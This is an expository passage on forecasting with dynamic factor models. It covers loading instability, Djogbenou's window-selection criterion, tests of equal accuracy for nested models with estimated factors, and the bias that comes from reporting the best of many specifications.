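Djogbenou extends this trade-off to estimated factors, for which the squared gap between the forecast and the conditional mean is of order 1/R + R²/T² + 1/N. The first two terms correspond to the middle columns of the table. The third is the direct effect of factor error, and changing the window does little to reduce it. For an average FRED-MD factor with a coefficient of 1, this effect is roughly 0.065, nearly four times the total for the best window above.

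### Changes in loadings and changes in coefficients

If the forecasting coefficients change, old data give a bad forecast even when the factors are estimated without error. Changes in the loadings affect the forecast only through the factor estimates, where they may cancel out. If some series become more sensitive to the factor and others less, a weighted average of a hundred series changes little.

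Changes in the loadings that all series share do not cancel. If every loading doubles, PCA cannot distinguish this from a doubling of the factor. The estimated factor doubles and its best-fitting coefficient halves, so the forecasting equation appears unstable even though the true coefficient has not changed.

In *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, Stock and Watson (2009) examined changes in the factor loadings separately from changes in the forecasting coefficients. They used 144 quarterly US series for 1959–2006 and a break in 1984, when the economy became less volatile. Many loadings changed around that date, but the PCA factors were stable. The best forecasts used factors estimated from the full sample, with coefficients that were either estimated from only part of the sample or allowed to vary over time. A forecaster can therefore use a long window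 for the factors and a short one for the regression.

Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability*, an article published in 2013, worked out how much loading instability PCA tolerates. They showed that the average squared factor error still shrinks like one over N or T, whichever is smaller, in three cases:

- Each loading receives fresh, independent noise every period. The noise need not shrink as the sample grows.
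- The loadings follow independent random walks, and N and T are equal. The total drift over the sample may be of order T^(−1/4), or 0.27 for 200 periods if we ignore constants. Stock and Watson's theorem of 2002 had allowed only T^(−1/2), or 0.07. If the forecaster needs only consistency and not the full rate, the drift can shrink arbitrarily slowly.
- Some loadings jump once, possibly all in the same direction. The number of affected series may grow like √N, which suggests about 10 in a panel of 100.

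PCA can estimate factors accurately even when their loadings follow random walks with enough drift that a good statistical test would almost certainly detect it. Strong evidence of unstable loadings, such as Stock and Watson found, therefore does not mean that the factors are poorly estimated.

Bates and colleagues also ran simulations with five factors. They matched the size of the break to the US data, in which the mean squared change in the loadings around 1984 was 21% of their mean square. In a panel of 100 series, this means that 35 have a break. The results below are for 100 series and 200 periods, with persistent factors and correlated errors. Closeness again means similarity to a forecast made with known factors.

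| Loadings | Factor accuracy | Closeness, five factors | Average number of factors selected | Closeness, selected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.96 | 0.93 | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| One break, 35 series | 0.94 | 0.92 | 5.3 | 0.93 |
| One break, 70 series | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 |
| Random walks, moderate | 0.92 | 0.94 | 8.0 | 0.95 |
| Random walks, large | 0.89 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 0.95 |
| Fresh noise, moderate | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.8 | −0.66 |

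Breaks and random walks made the information criterion select too many factors, up to the maximum of ten, but this did not hurt the forecasts. Fresh noise hurt them far more because the criterion then missed most of the factors, though Bates and colleagues think their design exaggerates this case. The target's coefficients were constant throughout, so the table shows only the loss of accuracy that comes through the factors.

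In real data, the loadings and the forecasting equation need not change at the same time. Massacci (2019), in *Unstable Diffusion Indexes*, allows them to break at different, unknown dates. In bond returns, he found a break in the early 1980s for some maturities, while the forecasting equations were stable for most of the calmer period that followed. Ludvigson and Ng's first out-of-sample forecasts, for 1985, used data from 1964 onwards, so their regressions may have mixed data from before and after the break.

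### Djogbenou's criterion

The ideal window is the one whose forecast comes closest to the conditional mean, which nobody observes. Djogbenou replaces the conditional mean with an estimate that allows for drift, extending the method that Inoue and colleagues had developed for observed predictors:

1. Choose a pilot window of R_0 months, longer than the windows under consideration, by cross-validation. Estimate the factors over it with PCA.
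2. Regress each series on the factors and on the factors multiplied by (t − T)/T, the distance from the end of the sample. The first set of coefficients estimates the loadings at date T, and the second estimates how fast they are changing.
3. Recompute the current factors using these loadings.
4. Regress the target on the pilot factors and the observed predictors, and on the same variables multiplied by (t − T)/T. Combine the resulting date-T coefficients with the current factors to get a reference forecast.
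5. For each candidate window R, re-estimate the factors and the regression from the last R months, make a forecast, and square its distance from the reference forecast.
6. Use the window with the smallest squared distance.

The reference forecast has less bias from outdated data but more noise. Fitting a straight line and using its end point gives an estimate with about four times the variance of a simple average over the same months. With many candidate windows, one of them will often give almost the same forecast as the reference. Djogbenou's simulations do not test using the reference forecast directly.

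Djogbenou proves that the ratio of the selected window's loss to the smallest loss among the candidate windows tends to one. The proof assumes a fixed number of strong factors, and loadings and coefficients that change smoothly. The result may fail if neither the loadings nor the coefficients change. The pilot window must also be small relative to T/√N, which is about 71 months for N = 126 series and T = 800 months. The final window must be much shorter than the pilot window but much longer than √N, or 11 months, which leaves a very narrow range of window lengths in US data.

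The simulations have one persistent factor and three settings. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, halfway through the sample, every loading rises by 2, the factor's coefficient rises from 1 to 3, and the regression constant rises from 1 to 5. In the third, the same changes happen gradually. For 100 series with uncorrelated errors, the table gives MSEs relative to a forecast from the full sample, calculated by squaring the published ratios. The ideal choice uses the true conditional mean.

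| Periods | How the window is chosen | No change | Sudden break | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Treating the factors as observed | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Djogbenou's criterion | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| | Ideal choice | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 500 | Treating the factors as observed | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| | Djogbenou's criterion | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| | Ideal choice | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

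The criterion comes close to the ideal choice and loses little accuracy when nothing changes. But its large gains over the full sample have little to do with factors. After the sudden break, the constant is 5, but a full-sample regression estimates it at about 3, the average of 1 and 5. This error alone raises the MSE from the noise variance of 1 to 5, so a perfect forecast would have a relative MSE of 1/5, or 0.20, almost exactly what the table shows. A jump of four noise standard deviations in the target's average is also far larger than most forecasters will encounter. The comparison with the method that treats factors as observed is more informative, because both methods face the same jump.

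Djogbenou does not apply the criterion to real data. The meta-analysis described earlier favoured rolling windows but could not separate the possible reasons. Another option is to estimate the date of the latest break and use only the data after it. *Forecasting in Factor Augmented Regressions under Structural Change* reports that this tends to produce better forecasts than expanding or rolling windows, and that the gain depends on when the breaks occur and how large they are.

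### Testing a model against one it contains

Stock and Watson's relative MSE of 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so the usual 95% interval is 0.04 to 1.10. If relative MSEs were normally distributed around 1 with that standard error, a value this low would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The normal distribution is wrong here because the factor model contains the autoregression. Setting the factor coefficients to zero gives the autoregression, so the two models are nested. If the factors are useless, the larger model still estimates their coefficients, and the estimation errors make its forecasts worse. With five useless predictors and 150 months of data, its expected MSE relative to the autoregression is about 1.03. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the added noise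 from the larger model's MSE before comparing the two models.

A second problem is that, with useless factors, the two forecasts become identical as the sample grows. The numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic then both shrink to zero, and the statistic need not have a normal distribution. Researchers use other statistics with their own tables of critical values. Write u_1 and u_2 for the forecast errors of the small and large models and P for the number of forecasts. Two common statistics are

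MSE-F = P × (MSE_1 − MSE_2)/MSE_2

ENC-F = Σ u_1(u_1 − u_2)/MSE_2

MSE-F compares the accuracy of the two models' forecasts, while ENC-F tests whether the large model's forecast contains information that the small model's forecast lacks. The numerator of ENC-F is half the sum of the noise-corrected differences in squared errors.

For a relative MSE of 0.57 and 336 forecasts, MSE-F is 336 × (1/0.57 − 1), or 253. The standard tables assume one-step forecasts, so they do not apply to these overlapping twelve-month forecasts. Dividing by twelve as a crude adjustment gives 21, whereas values of 2 or 3 are often significant in one-step tests. The models are also not strictly nested, because lags are selected separately for each. Still, the calculation suggests that 1.6 standard errors understates the evidence that the factors had some predictive power.

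A larger model can forecast no better than a smaller one even when its extra predictors have some predictive power, because their coefficients must be estimated. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, distinguish between a coefficient of zero and one too small to be worth estimating. With 100 months of data, and a predictor and noise that each have variance 1, estimating the coefficient adds about 0.01 to the MSE, so including the predictor lowers the MSE only if its coefficient is above 0.1 in magnitude. They developed a bootstrap test of whether the larger and smaller models are equally accurate at the actual sample size. This is more useful to a forecaster than testing whether the coefficient is zero, and a harder standard for the factors to meet.

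### When the extra predictors are estimated factors

In *Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated Factors*, Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2017) proved that the MSE-F and ENC-F statistics behave in large samples as if the factors were known, provided that √T/N → 0, so the existing critical values still apply. The result covers one-step forecasts from recursive windows, with a known number of factors that appear only in the larger model. The condition is sufficient, but they could not show that it is necessary.

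The result is plausible because noise cannot shrink a coefficient that is already zero, though it does make a useful factor harder to detect. Their simulations show both effects. These are the rejection rates of a 5% MSE-F test with 100 periods, half of them used for forecasting:

| Series N | Useless factor, known | Useless factor, estimated | Useful factor, known | Useful factor, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
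| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| 200 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

Even with ten series, where √T/N equals 1, error in the estimated factors did not produce false positives. It made the test miss a useful factor more often, but the loss of power was small with 50 or more series. With only 25 periods, ENC-F rejected too often, in about 10–12% of samples, but it did so with known factors too.

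Researchers need simulated critical values for longer horizons or changing volatility, but Gonçalves and colleagues did not prove that these values remain valid with estimated factors. Their theory also does not cover changing loadings or coefficients. Djogbenou notes that the effect of such changes on rolling-window versions of the tests is unclear.

Newer tests avoid the vanishing difference by measuring the two models' errors over partly different stretches of the test period. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* adapts these tests to factors built from plain averages, and *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) adapts them to factors with weaker loadings.

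### The best of many specifications

All these critical values apply to a single model chosen before the researcher sees the results. Gonçalves and colleagues forecast monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 with every combination of eight FRED-MD factors, 255 models in all, and reported the ten best. For 1985–2014, all ten beat the historical average significantly on both tests, but their MSE was only 1–2% lower. If none of the factors had predictive power, about 13 of the 255 models would still be expected to pass a 5% test. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that their significance markers do not account for this.

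Those forecasts also used each month's macroeconomic data before agencies would have published them. When Gonçalves and colleagues dated the data by when they were released, only six of the 255 models had a lower MSE than the historical average, and only two of those improvements were significant.

Choosing the best result from many methods can also produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a researcher tries ten methods that are all as accurate as the benchmark, and their estimated relative MSEs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.27. The lowest estimate will average 0.58, about the same as Stock and Watson's 0.57. The effect is smaller in practice because real methods resemble one another, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the lowest estimate would average 0.87.

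Stock and Watson's figure was not the best result of such a search, because another version of their factor forecast did slightly better. When a researcher reports the best of many models, a valid test has to compare it with the best result expected from chance alone across the same set of models, usually by simulation.

Window length is another setting that a researcher can search over, and results are often sensitive to it. Someone who tries every length from 60 to 240 months and reports the most accurate has tested 181 models. Choosing the window at each forecast date, using only the data available then, avoids picking it with hindsight. Djogbenou's criterion and the earlier one by Inoue and colleagues both work this way.
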